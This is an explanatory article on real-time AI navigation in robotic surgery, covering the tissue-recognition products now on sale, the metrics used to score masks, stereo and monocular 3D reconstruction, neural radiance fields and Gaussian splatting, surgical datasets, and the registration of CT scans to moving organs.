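# Real-time AI navigation and tissue recognition in robotic surgery

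## What AI adds to the surgeon's view in robotic surgery

Robotic surgery is a form of keyhole surgery in which the surgeon steers the instruments from a console instead of holding them. The surgeon works through small cuts and sees the part of the body being operated on only through an endoscope, a camera on a thin tube. AI software can analyse the camera picture during the operation and add the 3D shape of the tissue, the location of a tumour known from an earlier scan, or a colour over a nerve or duct that the surgeon must not cut. Much of the evidence for this software comes from laparoscopic surgery, which is keyhole surgery in the abdomen, usually with hand-held instruments and no robot, so it matters which kind of operation produced each result.

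### At the console

These robots are teleoperated, meaning their instruments follow the surgeon's hand movements. The best known is the da Vinci, made by the Californian company Intuitive. Intuitive (2026) counted 12,094 da Vinci systems in place on 30 September 2026. By May, more than 1,400 systems of the newest model, the da Vinci 5, were in place (Intuitive, 2026). The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA, 2025) lists three parts in its clearance record for that model: the surgeon's console, a cart beside the patient that carries the robot's arms, and a tower for the vision system.

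The team passes the endoscope and the instruments through small cuts and attaches them to the arms. The surgeon then sits at the console, looks into the viewer and takes hold of two hand controls. The stereo endoscope has two lenses a few millimetres apart, and the viewer shows each eye the image from the matching lens, so the surgeon sees depth. When the surgeon's hands turn, the jointed instrument tips turn inside the patient. An assistant at the bedside changes the instruments.

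The surgeon's view is sharp and magnified, but it covers a small area, and an instrument can slip out of it while its tip still touches tissue. The view also shows only surfaces. A ureter (the tube from kidney to bladder) under a layer of fat, or a tumour inside a kidney, stays invisible until the surgeon cuts down to it, and blood or smoke can hide the surfaces too. *手術中画像の認識支援に使用するプログラム医療機器の審査ポイント* (2026), a draft guide for applicants from Japan's Pharmaceuticals and Medical Devices Agency, gives the narrow view as the reason companies develop recognition software.

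The surgeon's sense of touch is even more limited. On da Vinci models before the fifth, surgeons had to judge how hard they were pulling by watching the tissue stretch. Some da Vinci 5 instruments now have sensors that measure force about 1,000 times a second, and the surgeon feels the push and pull in the hand controls, as Intuitive described when the instruments gained European approval in September 2026. The Force Gauge, an on-screen dial that Intuitive (2025) announced with US clearance, shows the same force on a scale from 0 to 6.5 newtons. This feedback still falls short of a fingertip, which a surgeon in open surgery can use to search for a hard lump or a pulsing artery. When the gauge came out, no one had yet demonstrated better recovery or organ function in patients, according to Fierce Biotech's *Intuitive adds real-time force 'speedometer,' instant replays to da Vinci 5 robot*.

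### One video frame, from camera to screen

A surgeon cutting a tumour out of a kidney may want the software to show where the tumour lies under the surface and which visible strand is the ureter. To do both, the software would have to process each video frame in five steps.

The camera takes a left and a right image at the same instant. Each is a grid of coloured pixels, with no distances or organ names.

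In the depth step, software matches each point of tissue in the left image with the same point in the right one. Near points shift more between the two images than far points do, so the software can calculate distance from the size of the shift and the spacing and focal length of the lenses. This produces a depth map, with one distance per pixel, which the software converts into a surface measured in millimetres from the camera, a process called 3D reconstruction. Like the surgeon's own view, the surface doesn't show the inside of the kidney.

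The alignment step, called registration, locates the tumour relative to the camera, including the parts the camera cannot see. It uses a 3D model of the kidney, its vessels and the tumour, which a technician or a program built from a CT or MRI scan taken before the operation. The model is in the scanner's coordinates, so the software has to find the transformation that places it in the patient's coordinates. For a rigid object, this is a rotation *R* and a shift *t*, which send each model point *p* to *Rp + t*. A kidney also bends when the patient lies on one side or the surgeon pulls on it, so the software may have to estimate a change of shape as well.

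Tissue labelling can run without either of those steps, using the colours and textures of a single image. Segmentation assigns a label, such as nerve or ureter, to each pixel. Developers train a neural network on frames in which surgeons have outlined the structure. The network then gives each pixel of a new frame a score between 0 and 1, its confidence that the pixel belongs to the structure, and the software keeps the pixels above a chosen threshold as a "mask". The mask follows the tissue as it looks now but covers only the visible surface. A registered scan also shows what lies below the surface, though it may be weeks old.

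Finally, the software draws the mask or the model over the live image in colours or outlines. The PMDA reviewers point out that, even when the underlying estimate is correct, this overlay can cover what the surgeon needs to see, mislead by spilling onto a neighbouring organ, or disappear against tissue of a similar colour. If the computer falls behind, the overlay appears where the tissue was a moment ago.

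None of the products on sale that this section covers runs the whole chain. EIRL Surgery LC, a Japanese program for laparoscopic gallbladder removal that Lpixel developed with the endoscope maker Olympus, is a clear example of the short route. The package insert, Lpixel's *医用画像解析ソフトウェア EIRL Surgery LC* (2026), lists only laparoscopic equipment, with no robot. Video goes from the Olympus camera system through a capture card into an ordinary Linux computer with a graphics processor. The program then marks four landmarks on a second monitor and leaves the main monitor unchanged. The landmarks are the bile duct outside the liver, the cystic duct (which drains the gallbladder), the lower edge of one liver segment, and a groove in the liver called Rouvière's sulcus.

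The program also tracks the stage of the operation. It turns the landmarks on once it steadily detects that the team has lifted the gallbladder, and off once the cystic duct is exposed. When the surgeon moves on to clipping, it displays a reminder to check the anatomy one last time, then stops its analysis. It uses no depth map or scan. Lpixel warns that blood and smoke degrade the result, that a marked region may be anatomically wrong or the wrong size, and that slow processing can displace it. The company also rules out use in patients with gallbladder cancer, severe inflammation or a bile duct that runs an unusual course, though surgeons might most want help with the last two.

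Eureka α, from the Tokyo company Anaut, works similarly but does accept video from a robot. According to Anaut's product catalogue (2025), it connects by a single cable to a da Vinci Xi (the model before the da Vinci 5) or an Olympus endoscope system, and needs no scan or other information from before the operation. It highlights loose connective tissue, the soft layer between organs along which surgeons separate them. It shades each pixel according to the network's confidence rather than filling an area with flat colour, and the team can change the highlighting's colour and transparency or make it blink. Anaut (2024) said at launch that the highlighted picture appears on a secondary monitor. This is a drawback in robotic surgery because the surgeon cannot see that monitor while looking into the console.

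According to Intuitive, hospitals can upload a patient's CT or MRI scan and receive a 3D model, which the surgeon can rotate, enlarge and make transparent at the da Vinci 5 console. The FDA record for this 3D Model Viewer covers displaying and manipulating the model, with no mention of aligning it with the live video. The surgeon turns the model until it resembles the live view and works out mentally how the two line up.

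### Scoring a mask

To measure how good a mask is, researchers compare it with a ground truth, the reference answer. For tissue this is usually an outline that one or more expert surgeons drew on the same frame, so it is itself a judgement, and experts disagree about blurred edges. Every pixel that both the model and the expert mark is a true positive (TP). A pixel that only the model marks is a false positive (FP), and one that only the expert marks is a false negative (FN). Two scores follow from these counts:

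Dice score = 2TP / (2TP + FP + FN)

Recall = TP / (TP + FN)

The Dice score is twice the overlap between the area the model marked and the area of the real structure, divided by the sum of the two areas. It ranges from 0 for no overlap to 1 for a perfect match. Recall is the share of the real structure that the model found.

If an expert's outline of a ureter covers 1,000 pixels and a model marks 800 pixels, 600 of them inside the outline, the model's Dice score is 1,200 / 1,800, or 0.67, and its recall is 0.60. A second model that marks 3,000 pixels, including the entire ureter, has a lower Dice score of 0.50 but a recall of 1. The second model may be safer for a surgeon trying not to cut the ureter, at least until the surgeon starts ignoring its markings because so many are false.

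Thin structures also score lower on Dice because of their geometry. Shifting a mask sideways by two pixels lowers the score to 0.98 for a strip 100 pixels wide, but to 0.80 for a strip 10 pixels wide. Nerves and ducts are thin, so their scores are not fairly comparable with those of a liver.

Lpixel's figures for EIRL Surgery LC depend heavily on what was scored. Twelve doctors outlined the landmarks in 44 videos of laparoscopic gallbladder removal, with and without the AI display. Six held Japan's specialist qualification in endoscopic surgery, and six were non-specialists who had led 10 to 49 operations. For the bile duct outside the liver, the doctors' Dice score against the reference outlines was 0.755 with the display and 0.735 without it. The difference of 0.020 (95% confidence interval 0.011 to 0.030) is statistically significant but small.

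For the cystic duct, Lpixel used a looser test, which the doctors passed if the centre of their outline fell inside the reference outline. They passed in 79.5% of 528 readings with the display and 76.1% without. For the other two landmarks, any overlap counted as correct, and the doctors passed more than 96% of the time with or without the display, which left almost no room for the software to improve their results. All of these figures come from doctors viewing recordings, so they don't measure the accuracy of the model alone or the rate of bile duct injury in patients.

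### Showing, warning and moving

Software can use the same mask in different ways. It may display the mask and leave the surgeon to interpret it, as Eureka α does. It may warn or advise, choosing when to alert the surgeon or what action to suggest. Or it may send its output to the robot's motors. A surgeon can ignore a wrongly coloured area, but somebody has to notice a wrong movement and stop it, and robots that act by themselves need a different kind of evidence.

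Medtronic's Instrument Exit Point analyzes video from Hugo, the company's teleoperated robot, and displays a warning when certain energy instruments leave the picture. These instruments cut or seal tissue with heat or current, so they can burn something out of sight. The software labels instruments but not tissue. It processes about 10 frames a second, according to *Deep learning-based instrument detection and tracking algorithm*, a copy of the US record from the consultancy Innolitics.

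The PMDA makes its own distinction between showing and advising. A company that wants to display anatomy must show that the display is accurate enough and does not disrupt the operation. If the software also proposes a cutting line, that line must match the one most surgeons who perform the operation would choose. To claim that the product reduces injuries, the company must test that claim in a clinical trial. As of June 2026, every program of this type approved in Japan was approved only for display. The distinction is a little blurred in practice, since EIRL Surgery LC's prompt for a final check before clipping is close to advice.

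### What surgeons can use at the end of 2026

| Product | What it adds | Operation and video source | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eureka α | Colour over loose connective tissue | Stomach, large intestine and groin hernia; da Vinci Xi or Olympus video | Approved in Japan on 12 April 2024 (Anaut) |
| EIRL Surgery LC | Four landmarks around the gallbladder | Laparoscopic gallbladder removal, no robot | Approved in Japan; package insert dated February 2026 (Lpixel) |
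| Instrument Exit Point | Notice that an energy instrument has left the view | Robotic surgery with Hugo | Cleared in the US on 4 June 2026 (FDA (2026)) |
| 3D Model Viewer | Model from a scan, without alignment | Robotic surgery with da Vinci 5 | Cleared in the US on 29 July 2025 (FDA) |
| Digital ruler | On-screen measurement from 3 to 15 cm | Robotic surgery with da Vinci 5 | Announced in May 2026, subject to US clearance (Intuitive) |

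Japan is well ahead in tissue recognition. Besides Eureka α and EIRL Surgery LC, the regulator's product list, PMDA's *主たる一般的名称 手術用画像認識支援プログラム*, contains two programs from Jmees, SurVis-Pel and SurVis-Hys. Approval has come before most of the clinical evidence. Lpixel announced the approval of EIRL Surgery LC only in May 2026 and plans to evaluate it in Japanese hospitals next, according to Washinmura's *Approval Granted for 'EIRL Surgery LC', an AI System Supporting Laparoscopic Cholecystectomy* (2026). Anaut led a project with several hospitals that ended in March 2026 and confirmed that teams could use Eureka α safely. AMED's *手術支援AIによる臨床現場の課題に対する改善効果の定量化・経済価値分析* (2026), a summary from Japan's medical research agency, describes shorter stomach and bowel cancer operations only as a possibility.

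Medtronic (2026) describes Touch Surgery Aide, which it previewed in July 2026, as an operating-room computer that can run several AI applications at once on live video. The product is easy to overrate because its US clearance covers only one application, Instrument Exit Point. Medtronic's *How AI is changing the way your doctor performs surgery* (2026) describes analysis of unusual-looking tissue as something for "someday". The company's surgical robot, Hugo, has had US clearance only since December 2025, for urology, and Medtronic has applied to add general and gynaecological surgery, as reported in The Robot Report's *Medtronic to launch AI compute platform for the operating room* (2026).

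Intuitive has the most robots but has not yet announced a product that labels tissue in the live da Vinci picture. Its AI works mainly after the operation. According to Intuitive, its Case Insights service evaluates video and instrument movements so that surgeons can review their technique. Gary Guthart, then the chief executive, told Citeline in 2025 that coaching during surgery was "not yet cleared" and would take a long time to validate. In July 2026 the company set out five layers of AI development: data, insights, guidance during surgery, "augmented dexterity" and "supervised autonomy". Intuitive (2026) presented the list as a vision and gave no date for the third layer, which would put AI guidance into the surgeon's live view.

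## Building a 3D model of the operative field from endoscope video

Current software can reconstruct the operative field, the part of the body that the surgeon sees and works on, to within a millimetre or two when the tissue is still and in plain view of both lenses. It is much less accurate when tissue is moving, bleeding, being cut or hidden behind an instrument. These errors can also misalign a CT scan with the patient, because alignment software often fits the scan to the reconstructed surface.

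### Depth from two lenses

Picture two identical lenses side by side, pointing straight ahead. The distance between them is *B*, and their focal length in pixels is *f*. A point of tissue lies at depth *Z* and a distance *X* to the right of the left lens. By similar triangles, it lands *fX/Z* pixels from the centre of the left image and *f(X − B)/Z* pixels from the centre of the right one. The difference between those two positions is the disparity, *d*:

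d = fB/Z, and therefore Z = fB/d

To calibrate the endoscope, a technician films a printed pattern of known size, which gives *f* and *B*. The software then has to find *d* for every pixel of every frame. It first warps the two images so that matching points lie in the same row, then searches along the row for the best match. Recent programs find the match with neural networks, which can use the area around a patch when the patch itself is smooth.

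No match is exact. Differentiating the formula gives the depth error that follows from a matching error of δd pixels:

δZ ≈ (Z²/fB) · δd

The depth error grows with the square of the distance. For example, if an endoscope has *f* = 1,000 pixels and *B* = 5 mm, tissue 80 mm away has a disparity of 62.5 pixels, and a one-pixel mistake shifts its estimated depth by about 1.3 mm. At 150 mm, the disparity falls to 33 pixels and the same mistake shifts the estimate by 4.5 mm. A surgeon can reduce the error by moving the camera closer, but this narrows the view even further. Spacing the lenses further apart would also help, but both have to fit in one thin tube.

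In *Diff2DGS*, Song, Stoyanov and colleagues (2026) tested three matching networks on SCARED, a set of da Vinci recordings of pig cadavers whose true surfaces were measured with a projector. The most accurate network, RAFT, had an average error of 1.16 pixels and 1.01 mm, roughly what the formula predicts for close-up work. But 4.6% of its pixels were off by more than three pixels, and with the example endoscope, a three-pixel error at a distance of 80 mm would be nearly 4 mm. Another network, STTR, had an average error of 11.31 mm.

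Caccianiga, Prokudin and colleagues (2026) ran a tougher test in *MV-dVRK*. They filmed freshly removed pig organs with a research version of the da Vinci that carried extra stereo endoscopes. With video from one endoscope, a matching network called FoundationStereo had a mean error of 1.6 mm, and its model came within 1 mm of only 39% of the reference surface. The reference included tissue that only the other endoscopes could see, which partly explains the low figure. Two things made the test easier. The researchers shifted, rotated and scaled each model to its best fit before scoring it, so they measured shape but not position. The organs also lay still, in the open, under extra lighting.

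### One lens and an unknown scale

With a single lens, a point at sideways distance *X* and depth *Z* appears at image position *fX/Z*, where *f* is the focal length. Doubling both distances leaves that position unchanged, so a small tumour close to the camera and a large one further away can produce identical images. Filming from several positions doesn't resolve this ambiguity, because doubling the camera's path along with every distance in the scene leaves every frame unchanged.

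The missing scale has to come from outside the pictures, such as from a second lens, an instrument of known width, or the robot's record of its own movements. In *SurgTAP-3D*, Guo, Dong and colleagues (2026) tracked instrument tips in 50 single-camera recordings from a research da Vinci. After they used the robot's joint readings to set the scale and position of each path, the remaining error was about 2.2 mm.

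Neural networks can still estimate depth from one image. An endoscope has its own light, so near tissue usually looks brighter than far tissue, and a network can learn this and similar cues from frames with measured depth. Developers can also train a network without measured depth. The network predicts the depth of one frame and the camera's movement to the next, software uses both to redraw the view, and training reduces the mismatch with the real frame. Both methods produce estimates whose accuracy depends on how closely the patient resembles the training videos. In the pig-organ test, a single-camera program called Endo3R had a mean error of 17 to 18 mm, even after Caccianiga and colleagues fitted its scale. Giving it 50 frames instead of two doubled the share of the surface within 1 mm, from 12% to 24%, but left the mean error about the same.

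Simultaneous localisation and mapping (SLAM), a technique from mobile robotics, makes fuller use of camera movement. The software picks out distinctive points, such as forks in blood vessels, and follows them from frame to frame. It works out which camera movement would explain their shifts, then calculates their depth by treating two frames as if they came from two lenses. Periodically, it adjusts all the camera positions and map points together, a step called bundle adjustment, to bring the points' predicted positions as close as possible to where they appeared in the images.

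These methods rely on the scene staying still. If a surgeon pulls a loop of bowel to the left while the camera is stationary, a SLAM program may calculate that the camera moved to the right and then add new tissue to the map in the wrong place.

### Neural radiance fields

A depth map covers one instant and has gaps wherever an instrument blocks the view. In *Neural Rendering for Stereo 3D Reconstruction of Deformable Tissues in Robotic Surgery*, Wang, Long and colleagues (2022) set out to build one moving model from a whole clip. Their method, EndoNeRF, adapts the neural radiance field, originally developed for photographs of still scenes.

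A radiance field is a function, stored in a neural network, that takes a position and a viewing direction and returns a colour *c* and a density *σ*. Empty space has a density near zero and tissue has a high one. To draw a pixel, the software follows a ray from the camera through that pixel, samples the field at points along it and blends the colours:

C = Σ Tᵢ (1 − exp(−σᵢδᵢ)) cᵢ

Here δᵢ is the spacing between samples and Tᵢ is the fraction of light that gets past the earlier ones. The software compares the drawn pixel with the recorded one, adjusts the network slightly to reduce the difference, and repeats this until the drawings match the video. Averaging distances instead of colours along the ray gives the depth.

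*A Review of 3D Reconstruction Techniques for Deformable Tissues in Robotic Surgery* (2024) describes EndoNeRF, which needs a second network because tissue moves. One network, F, stores a fixed shape. The other, G, takes a position *x* and a time *t* and returns a displacement, so the colour and density at that moment are F(x + G(x, t), v), where *v* is the viewing direction. EndoNeRF also avoids casting rays at instruments and takes most of its samples near the depth estimated by stereo matching. In training, it pulls the model's depth towards that estimate.

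EndoNeRF relies on existing depth estimates to model the shape of the tissue. According to the code page from Wang and colleagues, the user must supply the images, a depth map for each image, masks that mark the instruments, and the camera positions. Any error in the stereo depth maps can carry over into the finished model.

EndoNeRF, EndoSurf and LerPlane were too slow for live use. *Monocular Endoscopic Tissue 3D Reconstruction with Multi-Level Geometry Regularization* (Chen and Wang, 2026) lists about six hours of training per clip for EndoNeRF and a rendering speed of 0.2 frames a second. Rendering is slow because an image of 640 by 512 pixels, with 64 samples on each ray, needs about 21 million evaluations of the field. EndoSurf, in which Zha, Cheng and colleagues (2023) replaced density with the distance to the nearest surface, took about seven hours to train. LerPlane, a later method,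 cut training to eight minutes but still rendered less than one frame a second. Faster computers alone would not have made live use possible, because these methods need the complete clip before they can start training.

### Gaussian splatting

Gaussian splatting replaces the network that stores the scene with a long list of small, soft-edged blobs. Each blob has a centre *μ*, a matrix *Σ* that sets its size, stretch and orientation, an opacity and a colour. Its strength at a point *x* falls away from the centre as exp(−½(x − μ)ᵀΣ⁻¹(x − μ)). To draw an image, the software projects the blobs onto the picture, sorts them by depth and blends them from front to back:

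C = Σ cᵢaᵢ Π(1 − aⱼ), with the product over all blobs *j* in front of blob *i*

where *a* is a blob's opacity multiplied by its strength at that pixel. Graphics processors do this sort of work very quickly.

The software usually places the first blobs on the surface found by stereo matching. It then adjusts their positions, shapes, opacities and colours until images drawn from them match the video, adding or deleting blobs as it goes. A deformation model represents movement by changing each blob's position, rotation and size over time. Diff2DGS describes each change as a sum of bell-shaped curves over time, and fits the height, centre and width of every curve. Most versions still need camera positions, depth maps and instrument masks in advance.

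Chen and Wang list training times of about two minutes and rendering speeds of 60 to 170 frames a second for several Gaussian methods. The rendering speeds measure how fast a computer can draw a finished model, not how fast it can take in a new frame.

Nath, Tejero and colleagues (2025) built G-SHARP, a system from the chipmaker NVIDIA and the New York hospital group Northwell Health, on openly licensed code so that companies could use it in products. They adapted it to run on NVIDIA's compact computers for operating rooms and tested it on 63 frames, roughly four seconds of video, of tissue being pulled during a robotic prostate removal. Fitting the model took about two minutes, with 30 seconds for the basic shape and 90 for detail and movement. G-SHARP then drew more than 60 frames a second from the stored model, using only camera positions and times as live input. In effect, it replayed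 four seconds of surgery that had ended at least two minutes earlier. Nath and colleagues report how closely the images match the video but give no geometric error.

Diff2DGS, from University College London, uses flat discs instead of rounded blobs because tissue surfaces are sheet-like. It paints the instruments out of the video before building the model. Song and colleagues fitted a separate model to each clip and then rendered 212 to 232 frames a second. They also measured depth against a true surface, which is unusual in this field. On SCARED, the depth error over the whole scene was 10.53 mm, against 12.89 to 14.51 mm for three rival Gaussian methods.

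The root-mean-square error of 10.53 mm is ten times the average error of RAFT's plain stereo matching on the same dataset. The comparison is rough, because root-mean-square error gives large misses extra weight and the stereo test used only selected frames. The more elaborate model is not necessarily more accurate, but unlike plain stereo matching, it retains a continuous surface while the camera sees only part of it.

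*Track2Map* is the only one of the three that works through the video in order, as a system in the operating room would have to. Song, Bonilla and colleagues (2026), a team that includes two Intuitive researchers, designed it to avoid SLAM's confusion between moving tissue and a moving camera. It tracks many points and updates the camera position if most of them move in the same direction. If their directions vary widely, it treats the movement as tissue motion and holds the camera position fixed. When the researchers switched this rule off and gave the system badly distorted starting positions, image quality dropped sharply.

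Track2Map takes six seconds to process each frame. At 30 frames a second, 180 new frames arrive in that time, so its designers recommend using only selected frames. On StereoMIS, a set of da Vinci recordings of living pigs and patients, its estimate of the camera's path was off by 28.5 mm, compared with 107.7 mm for an earlier SLAM program. The reference path came from the robot's joint readings. *Learning How To Robustly Estimate Camera Pose in Endoscopic Videos* (2023), which introduced the dataset, acknowledges that these readings accumulate errors. The Track2Map evaluation does not report the error in the reconstructed surface. The direction rule can also fail when a large area of tissue moves as one, which may well happen as a patient breathes.

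### Why a realistic picture can hide wrong depth

Most of these papers score a model by drawing frames left out of the fitting and comparing them with the real ones. The usual measure is the peak signal-to-noise ratio (PSNR), in decibels. For pixel values between 0 and 1 it is

PSNR = 10 log₁₀(1/MSE)

where MSE is the mean squared difference between the two images. Higher is better, and depth appears nowhere in the formula.

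If a blob is moved twice as far from the camera along the line of sight and doubled in size, the picture from the original viewpoint barely changes. When the test frames come from almost the same viewpoint, as they do when the endoscope stays still, the wrong depth therefore has little effect on the model's test results. Chen and Wang show that surfaces from earlier Gaussian methods that had looked fine from the front appear distorted when the viewpoint moves.

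Song and colleagues tested Diff2DGS without the part of its training that penalises wrong depth. On StereoMIS, the PSNR fell from 34.40 to 33.76, about 16% more squared pixel error, which would be hard to notice by eye. The depth error rose from 3.79 to 9.80. Nath and colleagues included a depth penalty in G-SHARP but gave it a weight of only 0.001, compared with 1 for the basic colour difference, so its PSNR of 37.98 is weak evidence that its surface is in the right place.

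Some published depth errors are weak evidence as well. StereoMIS has no measured surface, so the depth errors in that experiment only measure differences from RAFT's estimates. SurgicalGS did better than Diff2DGS on this measure, but Song and colleagues point out that it had an advantage because it builds stereo depth into its model. The "ground truth" depth in Hamlyn, an older and widely used set of surgical videos, is also the output of stereo software, according to *Learning to Efficiently Adapt Foundation Models for Self-Supervised Endoscopic 3D Scene Reconstruction* (2025).

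### Better test data

| Dataset | What the camera filmed | Reference for the shape |
|---|---|---|
| SCARED | Pig cadavers, still tissue; da Vinci endoscope | Surface measured with projected light |
| EndoNeRF | Prostate removal in patients; da Vinci | None, only stereo estimates |
| StereoMIS | Living pigs and patients; da Vinci Xi | None; camera path from the robot's joints |
| MV-dVRK, still scenes | Removed pig organs; research da Vinci | Dense reconstruction, about 0.6 mm from an industrial scan |
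| Dresden 4D | Pig cadavers, pushed and pulled tissue; da Vinci Xi | Surface measured before and after each movement |
| SurgTAP-3D | Robotic and hand-held keyhole surgery in patients | None; software computed the labels |

*The Dresden Dataset for 4D Reconstruction of Non-Rigid Abdominal Surgical Scenes* (Docea, Younis and colleagues, 2026) fills a gap by pairing endoscope video of moving tissue with measurements of the tissue's surface. The team opened the abdomens of pig cadavers and scanned the tissue with a structured-light camera, which measures shape by projecting patterns. A surgeon then pushed or pulled the tissue with the robot, and the team scanned it again. They kept 98 of 150 recordings. In ten of those, the endoscope moved partway through, which lets researchers check whether a model correctly updates tissue that has gone out of view.

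The reference scans are not precise enough to resolve differences of a millimetre. After careful alignment, the typical distance between the scan and the stereo surface was still 2.37 mm, and only 58% of points lay within 3 mm. That distance includes both stereo error and imperfect alignment, which are hard to separate. The scans also capture only the start and end of each movement, in animals with no breathing, pulse or bleeding.

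SurgTAP-3D has the opposite strengths. It contains 4,549 short clips from real operations, about a third of them robotic, with procedures ranging from gallbladder removal to gastric bypass. But software computed the depths and movements from single-camera video, so the true scale is unknown. Guo and colleagues checked the labels for consistency, for example by testing whether points on an instrument stayed inside its outline, but they say such checks don't measure geometric accuracy. They also discarded blurred and overexposed frames. Researchers can use the dataset to test whether a program keeps working across many kinds of surgery, but not whether it is accurate to within 2 mm. None of these datasets includes living, moving human tissue with a measured surface.

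### Smoke, blood, reflections, instruments and cutting

Stereo matching relies on a point of tissue looking the same through both lenses. Wet tissue looks different through each lens because it reflects the endoscope's lamp, and the bright spot appears at a slightly different place on the tissue in each view. Matching the two spots therefore gives the distance to the lamp's mirror image instead of the surface. Smoke lowers the contrast that matching depends on, and the edges of a thick plume can produce a false surface in mid-air.

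Pooled blood also makes it hard to measure the distance to tissue. Its smooth surface has few details to match, and even a perfect match gives the distance to the top of the blood, not to the tissue beneath.

An instrument hides the tissue behind it and leaves a narrow strip along its edge that only one lens can see. The network can't match that strip between the two views, so it has to estimate the depth there without a match. Reconstruction programs usually rely on masks to exclude instruments, and Chen and Wang's method is designed to use masks for blood and smoke too. People drew the instrument masks for the EndoNeRF clips by hand. In a live operation, another network would have to produce them for every frame, and if it missed the edge of a grasper, the metal would become part of the tissue model.

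The labelling software behind SurgTAP-3D coped with brief smoke and bleeding, and with instruments that left the view for less than ten seconds. Longer absences, large obstructions and fast movements made its tracks drift or disappear.

Cutting causes a deeper problem because a deformation model bends one original shape, and a cut creates surfaces that the original never had. To keep the movement realistic, many methods also penalise neighbouring blobs that move apart. Chen and Wang's version compares the distance between neighbours with their distance in the first frame. Across a fresh cut, this penalty pulls the two edges back together, so the model may show tissue as joined when the surgeon has just divided it. Image scores do not reveal this problem. Diff2DGS scored slightly higher on EndoNeRF's cutting clip (38.23 decibels) than on its pulling clip (37.81 decibels).

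### Surfaces that the camera cannot see

When part of the surface is hidden, software can leave a hole or fill it in. In the pig-organ test, FoundationStereo left hidden anatomy blank, while Endo3R filled it in incorrectly. A surgeon can see a hole and allow for it, but a wrong surface is much harder to notice when it looks as solid as the rest.

If the camera saw an area before an instrument covered it, a system can fill in the hidden tissue from earlier frames. These frames are the most defensible source, but they become outdated as soon as the tissue moves. G-SHARP smooths over areas that instruments have covered to produce what Nath and colleagues call "plausible tissue interpolation". Diff2DGS copies what it can from earlier frames and generates the rest with a diffusion model, the kind of network behind many AI image generators. Song and colleagues acknowledge that such models can hallucinate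 when the surrounding frames don't constrain them closely enough.

They tested the filling by drawing artificial instrument shapes over SCARED video, so that the tissue underneath was known. The depth error in the covered areas was 8.21 mm, compared with 17.61 to 27.19 mm for the three other methods. This is an improvement, but 8 mm is still about twice the width of a ureter. The test was also easier than surgery, because the artificial shapes cast no shadows and the tissue behind them lay still, whereas a real grasper usually pulls on the tissue it hides. The team had also fine-tuned the diffusion model on SCARED sequences.

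The area hidden by an instrument is often the most dangerous part of the image because it surrounds the working tip. If a small vessel starts to bleed behind a grasper, the earlier frames show healthy tissue there, and a generative model trained mostly on healthy tissue will tend to fill in more of it, showing the surgeon a clean surface where there is blood.

Filling is still useful for a training simulator or a replay that removes the instruments to show what lay behind them. Both need a complete surface, and a wrong patch in either can't injure anyone directly. The case for filling is much weaker on the live view. At a minimum, the software should track which points the camera sees now, which it saw earlier and how long ago, and which it has never seen. It should draw filled-in surface differently or not at all, and leave it out of any distance measurement. G-SHARP already has much of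 what it would need to do this. It maps the areas that instruments have covered so that it can decide where to smooth, and it could use the same map to mark those areas on the screen.

More cameras would reduce the guesswork. When Caccianiga and colleagues added a second stereo endoscope, the share of the surface reconstructed to within 1 mm rose from 39% to 50%. It reached 67% with a third endoscope and a method that combined all the views. Today's surgical robots put only one stereo endoscope inside the patient, and each additional one would need its own entry point into the body.

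## Aligning scans and instruments with moving organs

To show what lies beneath the reconstructed surface, software has to register a CT or MRI scan to the patient. This works best on bone because bone keeps its shape. *Introduction to Fiducial Registration for Medical Applications* (Fitzpatrick, 2015) reports a mean error below 1 mm for a system that a Vanderbilt team tested on 102 patients in the 1990s, using markers implanted in bone. Soft organs are harder to register. *Accuracy and Reliability of an Augmented Reality Prototype for Robot-Assisted Partial Nephrectomy* (Rubat Baleuri, Pattou and colleagues, 2026) reports an error of about 5 mm even on printed kidneys, which can't bend or move with breathing as real ones do.

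### From scan to 3D model

A CT scan is a stack of cross-sections that form a block of small cells called voxels, each with a grey value. A technician or a neural network labels the voxels as kidney, tumour, artery and so on, and software wraps a mesh of small triangles around each labelled region. For a kidney, the hospital usually scans several times while an injected dye passes through the arteries, the veins and the channels that collect urine, so that each stands out in turn.

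Thick slices blur the edge of a tumour. Rubat Baleuri and colleagues ordered a new scan, with 0.6 mm slices, whenever the original had slices thicker than 1.5 mm or lacked one of the dye phases they needed. Surgeons may also combine two kinds of scan. In *Intraoperative Augmented Reality Visualization in Endoscopic Transsphenoidal Tumor Resection*, Tortolero, Hajtovic and colleagues (2025) modelled tumours around the pituitary gland, at the base of the skull, using CT for the skull and sinuses and MRI for the brain and tumour. The optic nerves and carotid arteries were drawn by hand, and each model took about 20 minutes to make. Aligning the model well does not correct a wrong outline, and the overlay has a crisp edge even when the outline is wrong.

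### Matching points

The simplest way to align a model is to find the same points in the scan and in the patient. These may be natural landmarks, such as a fork in a vessel, or markers that the team attached before the scan. Suppose there are *N* points, with positions *xᵢ* in the scan and *yᵢ* in the patient. The software looks for the rotation *R* and shift *t* that minimise the average squared distance between them:

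E(R, t) = (1/N) Σ |Rxᵢ + t − yᵢ|², with RᵀR = I and det R = 1

The two conditions keep the model rigid and stop it from turning into its own mirror image. Fitzpatrick gives an exact solution that takes six lines of code. The software first subtracts the average positions, x̄ and ȳ, from the two sets of points. It then combines the centred points into a 3 × 3 matrix, H = Σ(xᵢ − x̄)(yᵢ − ȳ)ᵀ, and factors this matrix as UΛVᵀ (a singular value decomposition). The answer is

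R = V diag(1, 1, det(VUᵀ)) Uᵀ and t = ȳ − Rx̄

This is the most likely alignment if the errors in locating the points are independent, normally distributed, and equally large at every point and in every direction. Errors on soft tissue rarely meet those conditions, partly because depth is harder to judge than sideways position.

People also make mistakes when matching points on an organ to points on a scan. *The effect of intraoperative imaging on surgical navigation for laparoscopic liver resection* (2019) describes animal experiments in which surgeons touched burn marks on the liver with an instrument, then had to find the same marks on a CT model by looking at the video. Inserted markers gave the true positions, so the researchers could measure how far off each choice was. A liver has few features to guide that choice, and any mistake becomes an error in the *xᵢ*.

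### Why a good fit can hide a wrong target

Target registration error is the distance between where the system places an anatomical point and where that point is in the patient. For a target at *p* in the scan and *q* in the patient, it is |Rp + t − q|, where R and t are the rotation and translation that align the scan with the patient. A fair test measures this error at points that were not used to compute the alignment. In spinal navigation, for example, *A Dual-Modal Hybrid Marker for Automatic Registration and Coordinate Hand-Over* (2026) describes computing the alignment from five markers and testing it on three others.

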